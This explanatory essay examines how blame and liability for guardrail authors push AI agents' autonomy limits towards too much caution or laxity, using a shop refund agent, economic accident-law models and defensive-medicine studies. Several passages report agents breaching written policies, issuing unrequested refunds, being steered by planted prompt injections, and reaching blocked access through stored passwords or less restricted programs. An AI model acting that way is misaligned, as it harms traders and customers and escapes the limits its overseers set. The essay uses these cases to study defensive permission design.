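# Whether blaming guardrail authors makes AI deployments too cautious or too lax

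## Who sets an AI agent's permissions, and how blame can reach them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Somebody has to decide which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. That boundary is the agent's autonomy limit, and the person or firm that sets it is the guardrail author. When an agent causes harm, those harmed look for someone to hold responsible, and the guardrail author is an obvious candidate. An author who expects to be blamed may keep the agent from work it would do well, while one who expects the blame to fall on somebody else may let it do too much.

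Suppose somebody has set a £100 limit on the refunds that an online shop's AI customer-service agent can give on its own. Larger refunds need a member of staff. The shop also sells goods for small outside traders, and refunds on those goods come out of the traders' money. The agent will sometimes pay customers who deserve nothing or refuse customers who deserve a refund.

### Who shapes the limit

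The developer, meaning the firm that makes the model or the agent product, sets permissions first. It decides when the product stops to ask and what happens if nobody changes the settings. Practice varies a good deal, even between modes of one developer's product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to switch this off or approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set a permission policy at all.

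Tool suppliers also set defaults. An agent that pays refunds through the payments company Stripe needs a key, a credential that lets software act on the shop's account. Under Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a refund made with a key tagged as an agent's needs a second person's approval by default. An administrator at the shop can delete this rule or limit it to refunds above a threshold, such as £100. The default covers only tagged keys, so it doesn't apply if the shop gives its agent an ordinary key.

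The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to its systems. It issues the credentials, sets the spending caps and decides who approves what. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes one deployer's method. Dayos, a business-automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer (password resets, for instance), proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not touch the remaining 10%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and temporary access, with human approval where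 appropriate, for the rest. A refund is hard to classify under such a scheme because the sum is small but IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions.

Individual employees enter a firm's agent settings. In IMDA's sketch of a typical organisation, executives define the permitted uses, product teams design the agent and security staff write the baseline guardrails. The employee who enters "100" on a settings page may be carrying out a policy, or may have picked a round number in a hurry. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so if a clerk may refund up to £50, the clerk's agent should refund no more than that.

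The last person involved is the user who clicks "approve" on a £150 refund. That approval may be a weak check if the user has hundreds to give. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Michael and Roesner point to earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much.

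Like control, knowledge is spread across different parties. Reed, Austria and colleagues observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that the developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how the shop will use it, while the shop knows its own business but may not know about those failures. So the party best placed to foresee a bad refund may not be the one that set the limit.

### Instructions and access

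Suppose the shop writes "never refund more than £100" into the agent's instructions but gives it a key that can refund any amount. The instruction makes larger refunds less likely, but the key still allows them. If the agent misreads a complaint, or follows an instruction that a customer has planted in a message (a prompt injection), the shop can lose as much as the key allows.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how often agents break written rules they were given. They gave agents running on three leading models of the time a retailer's policy and 114 simulated customer-service tasks, then added a separate program that checked each action against the policy before it took effect. The program blocked at least one action in 72 of the 342 combinations of task and model. Each combination ran four times, so the share of single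 conversations with a breach was probably lower. In those 72 combinations, the agents' success rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with the check than without it.

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested refunds in a simulation of a permission system that their employer sells. Their results show what such a system can do, not how it performs in a real shop. Their policy allowed a refund only after the customer had turned down a service extension and then a credit. When the agent could use every tool and only the written policy restrained it, it paid out too early in 9 of 30 runs. When a guard enforced the order of the steps, it never did. In another test, a customer demanded $1,200 from an agent with a cap of $500 per refund. No refund above $500 went through in 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid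 out $500 that nobody had asked for.

A cap limits the size of each mistake but doesn't improve the agent's judgment. It also has to apply to the right quantity, because an agent capped at £100 per refund can still lose £10,000 over a hundred refunds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends tying approval to money leaving the account, whichever tool the agent uses, so that it cannot avoid approval by splitting a large refund into small ones. Permission to read data also carries risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes the warning that anything an agent can read may also leave through its output, so a refund agent with access to the whole customer database could leak it without issuing a single refund.

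The case for controlling an agent's access, rather than only instructing it, gets stronger as agents improve. The central argument of *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is that no agent, however clever, can misuse a credential that does not exist. This holds only if the agent has no other way to get the same access. An agent without the right key might still find a stored administrator's password or ask a less restricted program to act for it, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists both as routes to close.

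### Too cautious and too lax

A limit is calibrated when allowing a little more autonomy would add as much expected harm as benefit for everyone affected, including customers and traders as well as the shop and its staff. A limit that allows less autonomy than this is too cautious, and one that allows more is too lax.

Suppose the shop cuts the limit to £10. Nearly every complaint now joins the queue, and customers wait while staff approve refunds that the agent would have got right. On Stripe's system, a request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. Some customers give up and shop elsewhere. There is no single incident that would lead anyone to trace these problems to the person who set the limit, and the shop's accounts don't record the customers who gave up.

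Now suppose the shop raises the limit to £2,000. The queue almost disappears, and for months nothing goes wrong. Then a fraudster finds wording that gets the agent to refund £1,900 of a trader's money for goods that were never returned. The trader and the amount lost are both known, and the log records which setting allowed the payment.

Researchers can measure both excessive caution and excessive laxity because they count completed work as well as damage. Palumbo and colleagues ran an agent through simulated office, travel and banking tasks, some of them with hostile instructions hidden in the material it read. With a simple built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict rule, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced successful attacks to 0.6% but completed tasks to 33.2%. With a finer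 rule, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. A manager who saw only the attack figures would choose the strict rule, unaware that it gave up nearly half the work possible under the finer one. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

### The routes by which blame arrives

Herbosch explains in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that an AI agent is a tool under current law, not a person. Nobody can sue it, so a claim must be against a firm or a human. The types of claim differ mainly in what the injured party must prove.

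Negligence law imposes liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The trader who lost £1,900 would have to show that £2,000 was a careless limit, perhaps because the shop never tested the agent against fraud, and that this carelessness caused the loss. If the shop took reasonable care, it pays nothing, even though the trader's loss is the same. Reasonable care also requires much less than perfection. Herbosch adopts the economic view that the law should minimise the combined cost of precautions and injuries. Each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs drastically more than the last, so on this view some errors are not worth preventing.

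Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The most relevant form here is strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer, in this case the developer, liable for harm from a defective product. The injured party still has to prove a defect, and in most legal systems the rule covers injury and property damage but seldom a purely financial loss like the trader's. Courts are also wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the trader would probably start with the contract.

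A party to a contract can usually sue for breach without proving carelessness. The AI agent is not a party, so the claim is against the business, as the law firm Knights notes in *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*. The business can then try to recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it.

An employer is also liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the employee who entered £2,000 was negligent, the shop pays. Whether this rule should extend to the agent is disputed. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares an agent that drifts from its authorised task to an employee on a "frolic", for whom an employer is traditionally not liable, and also looks to strict product liability. Herbosch considers the employment analogy misplaced because a tool is not an employee.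 The disagreement matters to guardrail authors because Yao's approach depends on where the agent departed from what its user had authorised, so a clearly written limit might protect the shop even when the agent exceeded it.

Regulators can impose penalties without waiting for a victim to sue. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, and according to its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate customers too. A business can also be blamed for an overly cautious agent, because customers have a legal right to some refunds, and a shop whose agent wrongly refuses or delays them may be breaking the law.

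When several parties are at fault for one loss, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole amount from any one of them. If the shop is bankrupt, a trader could claim the full £1,900 from a developer, even if the developer's share of the fault was small.

### What the firm risks and what the employee risks

Legal liability is what a court or regulator can make somebody pay. Blame is broader, and one often occurs without the other. Under strict liability, a firm can have to pay for harm that nobody thinks was its fault. An employee can lose a job over a refund that led to no legal claim.

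Claimants rarely pursue the employee who typed the number, because the employee often can't pay the full damages and the employer has more money. In most countries the employee is still liable for their own negligence, but what they have to fear instead is a reprimand, a missed promotion or dismissal, and a manager can decide on any of these with much less evidence than a court would need. In some regulated industries, including finance, individuals also answer directly to the regulator, as Reed and colleagues point out.

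The shop and its employee therefore have different incentives. A shop that pays 20,000 refunds a month can treat some fraud as a running cost and weigh it against the wages it saves. The employee sees little of the saving but gets most of the reprimand, which is a reason to choose a £10 limit. If the employee's manager looks only at how fast the queue moves, however, a £2,000 limit is safer for the employee's career. The shop may also prefer the higher limit if the losses fall on traders who cannot prove whose fault they were.

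Whether blame makes agents too cautious or too lax therefore depends on who bears it, for which errors and by what standard, and whether it costs a firm money or harms an employee's career. The question is which allocation of blame would lead a self-interested guardrail author to set a calibrated limit. In the shop, the person choosing between £100 and £110 would need as much reason to care about the customer's wait as about the trader's loss.

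## What economic models of liability predict about the limit a person will set

Economists who study accident law write this balance as an equation. Let x be the amount of autonomy an agent has, B(x) the benefit of that much autonomy, and L(x) the harm that other people can expect from it. Each further step of autonomy usually brings less extra benefit than the step before, because the easy tasks come first, and more extra harm. Benefit exceeds harm by the widest margin at the level x* where one more small step would add equally to both:

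B'(x*) = L'(x*)

B' and L' are the rates at which benefit and harm grow as x rises, and x* is the calibrated limit. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, apply this condition to a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. In their example, x is the risk the railway creates by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters.

### Who gets the benefit and who pays for the harm

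In the online shop, let x be the agent's refund limit in units of £20, and measure benefit B and harm L in thousands of pounds a year. Suppose that B = 20x − x² and L = x², which are invented curves chosen for easy arithmetic. Then B' = 20 − 2x and L' = 2x. These are equal when x is 5, so the calibrated limit is £100. At that limit the agent brings £75,000 of benefit and £25,000 of harm a year, a net gain of £50,000.

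Few guardrail authors receive all of the benefit or pay for all of the harm. An author who receives a share b of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm will keep raising the limit until bB' = hL'. With these curves that means b(20 − 2x) = 2hx, or

x = 10b/(b + h)

The limit is too cautious when h exceeds b and too lax when b exceeds h.

| Guardrail author | b | h | x | Refund limit | Harm to others | Net gain to everyone |
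|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who gets all the benefit and pays for all the harm | 1 | 1 | 5 | £100 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| Employee who gets a fifth of the benefit and all the blame | 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 | £33 | £3,000 | £28,000 |
| Firm that gets all the benefit and pays for a quarter of the harm | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | £160 | £64,000 | £32,000 |

Of the three limits, the employee's causes the least harm but also produces the smallest net gain. With other curves, the firm's limit could easily be worse than the employee's.

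In this formula, the limit depends only on the ratio of b to h. The shop could therefore correct the employee's caution either by rewarding short queues as heavily as it punishes losses or by cutting the blame for losses to a fifth. Either change would bring the limit to £100. A regulator who fines shops for slow refunds has a similar effect on the firm, since the customer's wait then costs the shop money. The formula doesn't account for effort, though. An employee with a hundredth of both the benefit and the harm has balanced incentives but little reason to spend an afternoon working out the right limit.

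Under strict liability, h is 1 if the firm can pay and every victim claims and recovers the full loss. If traders recover only a quarter of what they lose, because most never notice the loss or can't prove their case, h is a quarter and the firm sets a limit of £160.

Under negligence, the amount the author pays jumps once the limit exceeds the legal standard. Suppose everyone knows that a court will treat £100 as the highest reasonable limit. An owner who sets £100 keeps the £75,000 of benefit and pays no damages. An owner who sets £101 has failed to take reasonable care and, if damages cover all the harm, must expect to pay about £25,000 a year. The owner gains far less than that from the extra pound, so the limit stays at £100. When the standard is clear and set at the right level, negligence and strict liability lead to the same limit.

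### When nobody knows where the court will draw the line

No court has announced a reasonable refund limit for an AI agent, so the person who sets one has to guess. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives three reasons why people may be unsure whether a court will find them negligent. The court may choose an unexpected standard, it may misjudge what they did, and they can't fully control their own care from moment to moment. Shavell extends the last reason to people who operate machines that sometimes behave erratically.

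Calfee and Craswell model the uncertain standard. The author chooses x first, and a court later picks a threshold. If x turns out to be above the threshold, the author pays for all the harm, L(x). Otherwise the author pays nothing. Write F(x) for the chance that the threshold falls below x, which is also the chance of having to pay. An author who keeps all the benefit can then expect to end up with

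B(x) − F(x)L(x)

The gain from a little more autonomy is the rate at which this grows, B'(x) − F(x)L'(x) − F'(x)L(x). At the calibrated limit B' equals L', so the gain becomes

[1 − F(x*)]L'(x*) − F'(x*)L(x*)

If this is positive, the author goes above the calibrated limit, and if it is negative the author stays below.

The first part of the expression pushes towards laxity, because with probability 1 − F the court will find no fault and somebody else will bear the extra harm. Economists had long known this effect from studies of crime, where the chance of escape makes any punishment a weaker deterrent. Calfee and Craswell added the second part, which pushes towards caution. A lower limit makes a finding of fault less likely, so the author is more likely to pay nothing, even for harm that would have happened at a sensible limit.

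To compare the two using the shop's numbers, let the threshold be equally likely to fall anywhere within w units of 5. Then F(5) is one half for any w, and F' is 1/(2w). L'(5) is 10 and L(5) is 25, so the expression comes to 5 − 12.5/w, which is zero when w is 2.5. The author is too cautious if w is smaller and too lax if it is larger.

| Where the court's threshold may fall | w | Limit if damages cover all the harm | Limit if damages cover only the extra harm |
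|---|---|---|---|
| £80 to £120 | 1 | £88 (x = 4.4) | £112 (x = 5.6) |
| £50 to £150 | 2.5 | £100 (x = 5) | £119 (x = 5.9) |
| £20 to £180 | 4 | £107 (x = 5.3) | £122 (x = 6.1) |

In every row of this table, an author who sets the limit at £100 has an even chance of avoiding liability. The rows differ in how much a slightly lower limit reduces the risk. If the threshold could be anywhere from £80 to £120, lowering the limit by £2 reduces the chance of having to pay by five percentage points. If it could be anywhere from £20 to £180, the same change reduces the chance by only 1.25 points, which is hardly worth the lost business. A little uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes the author cautious, while a lot makes the author lax.

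The effects differ in strength. With these curves, the author is most cautious when the threshold could fall anywhere between about £85 and £115, and then sets the limit at £85, the bottom of the range. Even if the threshold could fall anywhere from £0 to £200, the author would set a limit no higher than £110, far below the £160 set by the firm that pays for a quarter of the harm. In this example, vague law alone does little to produce reckless limits as long as victims sue and the author can pay.

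The result also depends on how much harm remains at the calibrated limit, L(x*) in the expression. If that limit removes almost all of the risk, the author has little to lose from being found at fault, and the incentive towards laxity dominates. If a good deal of harm remains, the author has more to lose and sets a stricter limit. An agent that makes many small mistakes however well its owner restricts it is therefore a likely candidate for excessive caution.

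Shavell emphasizes excessive care more than Calfee and Craswell do, calling it a fairly general consequence of uncertainty about what a court will find. In one of his examples, an accident would cost 100 and a person can take no care, moderate care at a cost of 3, or high care at a cost of 5. Moderate care is best for society. But the court misjudges the person's care by one level a third of the time and by two levels one time in twenty. Counting both the cost of care and expected damages, a person loses 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. Everyone therefore chooses high care, even though a court judging someone who took moderate care is as likely to err in their favour as against them.

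People in this position will favour precautions they can prove they took. Shavell gives the example of a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart but also orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record. Whether real doctors behave like this is a question for the natural experiments on malpractice law. For an AI agent, the equivalent is probably the approval prompt, which logs that a human agreed whether or not they read the request. An author worried about a lawsuit might therefore add prompts well beyond the number that helps prevent bad refunds.

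### Damages for the extra harm only

In Calfee and Craswell's model, the push towards caution exists only because an author who goes slightly over the threshold has to pay for all the harm. Courts do not always require this, because a defendant can often argue that part of the loss would have happened anyway. Suppose a fraudster gets £1,900 out of an agent with a £2,000 limit, and the court decides that a careful shop would have allowed at most £500. If the fraudster would still have taken £500 under the lower limit, the carelessness caused only £1,400 of the loss.

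When damages cover only the extra harm, an author who exceeds the threshold by a pound owes almost nothing. Lowering the limit slightly no longer avoids a large bill, so the term F'(x*)L(x*) drops out. The remaining term, [1 − F(x*)]L'(x*), can never be negative. The author is too lax at every degree of vagueness, as the last column of the table shows, and the £88 in the first row becomes £112.

Which rule applies may depend on the kind of limit. According to Calfee and Craswell, courts in common-law countries often restrict damages to the extra harm when they know exactly how much harm a careful defendant would have caused, but sometimes award the whole loss when carelessness only made an accident more likely. A cap on refunds is the first kind of case, since the log records the amounts. Having staff check a sample of refunds monthly instead of weekly is closer to the second, because nobody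 can tell whether a weekly check would have caught a particular fraud. If so, vague law would lead to higher spending caps but also more supervision. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on negligence and strict liability, cite the German civil code as an example of damages limited to the extra harm. They add that an advantage of this rule is that if a court demands far too much care, a defendant can take the right amount instead and pay a small sum.

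A legislator who knew the curves could correct either error by changing the size of the award. If damages cover only the extra harm, the traditional remedy is to divide them by the chance of having to pay. In the shop example that chance is one half at £100, so double damages would bring the limit back to £100. If damages cover all the harm, doubling them would make a cautious author even more cautious. The right award is then 57% of the harm if the threshold lies between £80 and £120, and 123% if it lies between £20 and £180. No court has the information to calculate the right award for AI agents, but heavier damages for careless guardrail authors are a poor idea if a vague standard is already making the authors too cautious.

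The same reasoning applies when a court divides blame among several parties. Calfee and Craswell observe that F(x) can stand for the share of the loss that a defendant must pay, as long as that share grows as the defendant's conduct gets worse. A shop that expects a court to split the loss between it and the developer can therefore also be too cautious or too lax. It may lower the limit to reduce both the loss and its share of the loss.

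### An argument in favour of vague standards

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, accept that uncertainty distorts a single defendant's choices but argue that it can help when defendants differ. Courts usually apply one standard to everyone, based on an average person, because they can't measure each defendant's circumstances. If that standard is perfectly clear, people in very different situations all do exactly what it requires. A vague standard gives them no exact level to meet, so each person's own costs and benefits have more influence on what they do.

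The shop example shows this if we compare two shops with the same harm as before, one that gains less from autonomy (B = 16x − x²) and one that gains more (B = 24x − x²). Their calibrated limits are £80 and £120. Under a clear threshold of £100, both set £100. If the threshold may fall anywhere between £50 and £150, the first shop sets £88 and the second £111, each closer to its calibrated limit.

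Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add a second effect. People guess what is reasonable partly from their own situation, so those who can easily take precautions tend to assume that the law expects more caution. A shop owner with staff on hand to approve refunds may well think a court would expect every shop to have staff approve them.

This is an advantage for AI agents, whose uses range from resetting passwords to moving money. The advantage is greatest where the standard is moderately vague. In the shop example, £50 to £150 happens to be the range where the average author is neither too cautious nor too lax, and a narrower range would lower both shops' limits. A legislator considering a single clear rule for all agents would have to weigh its certainty against its poor fit for some shops.

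### Authors who cannot pay, and authors who fear a loss

So far the author has been able to pay whatever a court awards. Suppose now that the harm comes as a single event. Each year there is an x² per cent chance that a gang of fraudsters will drain £100,000 from the shop's traders through a long series of refunds. At a £100 limit the chance is 25%, so the expected harm is still £25,000. If the shop owns only £25,000, it can lose no more than that, however large the award. It then bears a quarter of the harm and, under strict liability, sets a limit of £160. An author with no assets would set £200, the point at which more autonomy stops being useful even to the shop.

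Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and observes that it can affect large companies as well as poor individuals, if they could cause a disaster bigger than their assets. It weakens some precautions more than others. A shop with £25,000 still has a reason to make fraud less likely, but it has no financial reason to install a daily cap that would reduce a fraud from £1 million to £100,000, because either loss would bankrupt it. Owners can worsen the problem by moving assets out of reach, into a relative's name or a holding company.

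Negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, as long as the standard is clear. A shop that keeps to a known standard of £100 pays no damages and gets £75,000 of benefit. If it can pay for only half of the harm, it can make at most about £67,000 by breaking the standard, so it complies. Under strict liability, the same shop would set a limit of £133. A shop that can pay for only a quarter of the harm can make £80,000 by breaking the standard, so it sets £160 under either rule. With these curves, compliance pays as long as the shop can cover at least a third of the harm. Shavell notes that the jump in liability for breaking the standard gives people a reason to be careful even when they cannot pay in full.

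Employees can rarely pay either, which is one argument for making their employer liable. Shavell argues that an employer that can see and control the setting will insist on the right one, because it will be paying for the mistakes. An employer that can't will instead punish bad outcomes with demotion or dismissal, so an employee with few assets can still end up in the second row of the first table. Shavell's other remedies include direct regulation, criminal penalties and a minimum level of assets for anyone who wants to carry on the activity. The asset minimum would also shut out a small shop whose agent did much good and little harm. Liability insurance may help too, if the insurer can see the setting and charges accordingly.

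Fear of large losses works in the opposite direction. Calfee and Craswell's basic model assumes people care only about averages, so a one-in-ten chance of losing £100,000 is as bad as a certain loss of £10,000. Most individuals would much prefer the certain loss. Calfee and Craswell show that this risk aversion strengthens the push towards caution when damages cover all the harm. An owner who would pay £1.50 to be rid of each £1 of expected damages behaves roughly as if h were 1.5, and sets the limit at £80.

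A sole trader has far more reason to be nervous about a loss than a big retailer, but may also be unable to pay for it. Nervousness lowers the limit and inability to pay raises it, so the two errors can offset each other. If the trader can cover two thirds of the harm and dislikes risk as much as the owner who sets £80, h returns to 1 and the limit to £100. The errors need not be the same size, so it would be rash to rely on this.

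### How much the agent is used

A limit governs what an agent may do each time somebody uses it. The total harm also depends on how often people use it, and negligence law does little about that. In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity is worth 100 to the person who carries it out. Reasonable precautions cost 80 and still leave 30 of harm, so society loses 10. But a person who takes the precautions isn't negligent and doesn't pay for the harm, so they go ahead and make a profit of 20.

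Shavell, who introduced the distinction between care and activity, works through a case in which people choose how many times to do something. Each time costs 3 in reasonable care and causes 10 of expected harm. Doing it once is worth 40, twice 60, three times 69 and four times 71. The second time adds 20, more than the full cost of 13, but the third adds only 9, so doing it twice is best. Under strict liability people stop at two because they pay the full 13 each time. Under negligence they pay only the 3 for care, so they stop at three.

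An online retailer could do the same with its agent. Suppose it has set a reasonable £100 limit and is deciding whether to use the agent for another line of goods, where it would bring £20,000 of benefit and do £25,000 of harm to traders. The retailer wouldn't go ahead under strict liability, but it would under negligence, because it has already taken reasonable care by setting the £100 limit. The agent may therefore be doing too much even if every individual limit is calibrated.

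Courts could in principle ask whether the retailer should have used the agent at all. Shavell explains that they seldom ask such questions because they would have to know how much the activity was worth to the defendant and how often the defendant did it, whereas care at the time of the accident is easier to establish. With agents, frequency is less of a problem because logs record how many refunds they have paid, but the value of the activity is still hard to establish. Shavell also applies the argument to aspects of care that a court finds hard to observe, such as how often a driver glances at the mirror. A retailer that expects the court to examine its refund limit, but not how attentively its staff review the agent's work, therefore has more reason to set the limit well than to review the work well.

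The liability rule also affects prices. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make, plus 2 to make safely, and still causes 3 of expected harm to strangers. Competing firms sell it for 15 under strict liability but for 12 under negligence. At 12, a customer who values it at 13 buys it although it costs society 15. An AI agent whose price leaves out the harm it does to outsiders will likewise attract some deployers who value it at less than its full cost to society.

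How much this matters depends on the harm that remains after reasonable care. That harm is probably slight for an agent that resets passwords, but it may be considerable for agents that move other people's money, and the case for strict liability is stronger there. However, under strict liability, victims who know they will be fully compensated have less reason to protect themselves. For example, a trader who is sure of compensation may not hurry to report that a parcel never came back.

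### When a contract undoes the law's allocation

If the developer and the deployer have a contract, it may make no difference which of them the law requires to pay damages, though legislators spend much effort on that question. If the law moves £25,000 a year of expected damages from the shop to the developer, the developer can add £25,000 to its fee. The shop then pays in fees what it used to pay in damages, and neither firm is better or worse off.

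In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) derives this result for a market with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, and the firms add their own safety training and then compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. When Tsoy moves part of that cost to the provider, the fees rise, but spending on safety and everyone's profits stay the same.

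Adding new liability, unlike redividing existing liability, changes the firms' behaviour. Accidents cost them more, which gives them a reason to spend more on prevention. But the business is also less profitable, so they sell less and a safer AI model is worth less to them. The first effect is stronger if safety training can remove most of the new cost. For a legislator, the total that the two firms have to pay therefore matters more in Tsoy's model than how the law divides it.

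The result assumes that the firms are all alike, that the cost of accidents grows in proportion to use, and that the AI model isn't so valuable that one firm could use it to drive out the rest. Tsoy is considering everyday errors rather than catastrophes. When the provider becomes liable, it negotiates the fee and the firm's safety training together with each firm, so it can insist on a minimum amount of training. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful, whereas lowering a refund limit always sends some good refunds to the queue. Tsoy's model can therefore show that shifting liability changes nothing, but not whether the firms started out too cautious. The unchanged outcome isn't necessarily good either, since Tsoy finds that the provider may spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because bargaining leaves it with only part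 of the value that its spending creates.

The assumption about bargaining is the one most likely to fail for autonomy limits. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, while the shop keeps the benefit and chooses the limit. If the developer can see the limit, it can charge the shop x² for it. The shop's bill then includes all the harm, so it sets the limit at £100. If the developer can't see the limit and charges a flat fee, a higher limit costs the shop nothing. The shop then sets the limit at £200, where the harm is £100,000 a year, which equals the entire benefit. A developer who foresaw this would have to charge so much that the shop would gain nothing from the agent. Both firms would do better if the developer fixed the limit in the product, or could read the shop's setting from the logs and charge for it.

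This helps reconcile Tsoy's result with a warning in another work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that shields one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little to prevent it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory system behind the error is not. If the parties can specify in the contract how well the memory system must work, and can check that it does, the designer will bear the cost of its faults through the price. If they can't, it matters whom the law holds liable. The agents that firms deploy today probably include both cases. Either party can verify a spending cap, which is a single number, but how carefully someone tested the agent is much harder to write into a contract.

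Insolvency also prevents firms from using a contract to reverse the way the law allocates liability. In the earlier example, a single fraud causes £100,000 of harm and the shop has £25,000. If the developer is rich but victims can sue only the shop, the two firms together bear a quarter of the harm. They have no reason to agree on a limit below £160, and changing the fee between them does not affect the traders' losses. If victims can also collect from the developer, the firms together bear all of the harm. A developer who can see the setting will then insist on £100, even if the shop has promised to reimburse it, because that promise is worth at most £25,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) recommends joint and several liability in the United States partly for this reason, after mock jurors shifted blame towards users, who usually have less money than deployers. It accepts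 that the rule could be expensive for small developers and deployers.

Contracts don't bind a stranger who never signed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that they allocate losses between deployer and provider but not to the person harmed. The firms can decide which of them will finally pay a stranger's claim, but they can't agree to remove the claim. If the law gives the stranger no claim, the firms have no financial reason to count the harm. In the shop example, h would then be zero, whatever the contract said about the developer.

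Customers who know the risks are in a better position than strangers. Shavell imagines a product that costs 10 to make and causes its buyers 9 of expected harm, which the maker could reduce to 3 by spending 2 more. Without liability, informed buyers see a true cost of 19 for the careless version and 15 for the careful one, so a careless firm loses its customers. Uninformed buyers see only the prices of 10 and 12, so the careful firm loses its customers.

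The shop's outside traders fall between the two. They have a contract with the shop, so they could demand lower commission or a promise of compensation in return for the risk that its agent will give away their money. But they would have to know the refund limit to do so, and the shop has little reason to publish a high one.

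## Doctors who can be sued: natural experiments on defensive medicine

Shavell's doctor, who orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record, is practising defensive medicine, which is care that departs from good practice mainly because the doctor fears a lawsuit. Economists have studied it since the 1990s with natural experiments, in which a change in the law or an accident of administration gives some patients a stronger right to sue than similar patients have. No comparable body of research exists on the people who set AI agents' permissions, so medicine is a useful test of whether real decision-makers respond to liability as the models predict.

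Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* describes a survey of doctors in which David Studdert and colleagues defined two forms of defensive medicine. Assurance behaviour means adding services of little or no medical value, such as tests and referrals, to prevent a bad outcome, discourage a claim or persuade a court that the care met the legal standard. Avoidance behaviour means keeping away from legal risk, for example by refusing difficult patients or giving up procedures that often go wrong.

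In the online shop, assurance would be a rule that staff must approve £15 refunds, even though they almost never reject one. Passing the request to a manager who knows no more than the clerk would be like a needless referral. Avoidance would be not using a refund agent at all, or keeping it away from the outside traders' goods. Either can leave the agent with less autonomy than the calibrated limit would allow. Extra approvals are easier to detect because they appear in the logs, while an agent that was never deployed leaves none.

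### Patients who could not sue

Measuring defensive medicine requires comparing similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such patients in the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that soldiers could not sue the government for injuries "incident to military service", including in two claims over harm by Army surgeons. Active-duty patients in the study therefore could not sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, though they could sue a civilian hospital. Family members and retirees could sue in either place.

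| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Family member or retiree | Could sue | Could sue |

The second row helps separate the effect of the right to sue from other differences between military and civilian hospitals, which the first row alone would mix together. In an invented example, a stay for an active-duty patient costs $9,300 at a military hospital and $10,000 at a civilian one, while a stay for a family member costs $9,800 and $10,000. Family members can sue in both places, so their $200 gap must have some other cause. Subtracting it from the $700 gap for active-duty patients leaves $500, or 5%, as the estimated effect of immunity.

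The real estimate was also about 5%. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) reports that the study used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on hospital inpatients, whose treatment carries more legal risk. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. The tests Frakes and Gruber counted range from X-rays to spinal taps and include the electrocardiogram in Shavell's example.

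Patients who choose a civilian hospital may be sicker in ways that the records don't show. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of 15 military hospitals during the period. After a closure, patients who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital were 23% less likely to receive their inpatient care at one. Moving to a civilian hospital gave active-duty patients the right to sue. In the year after a closure, their treatment became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients nearby, measured by the resources each stay used.

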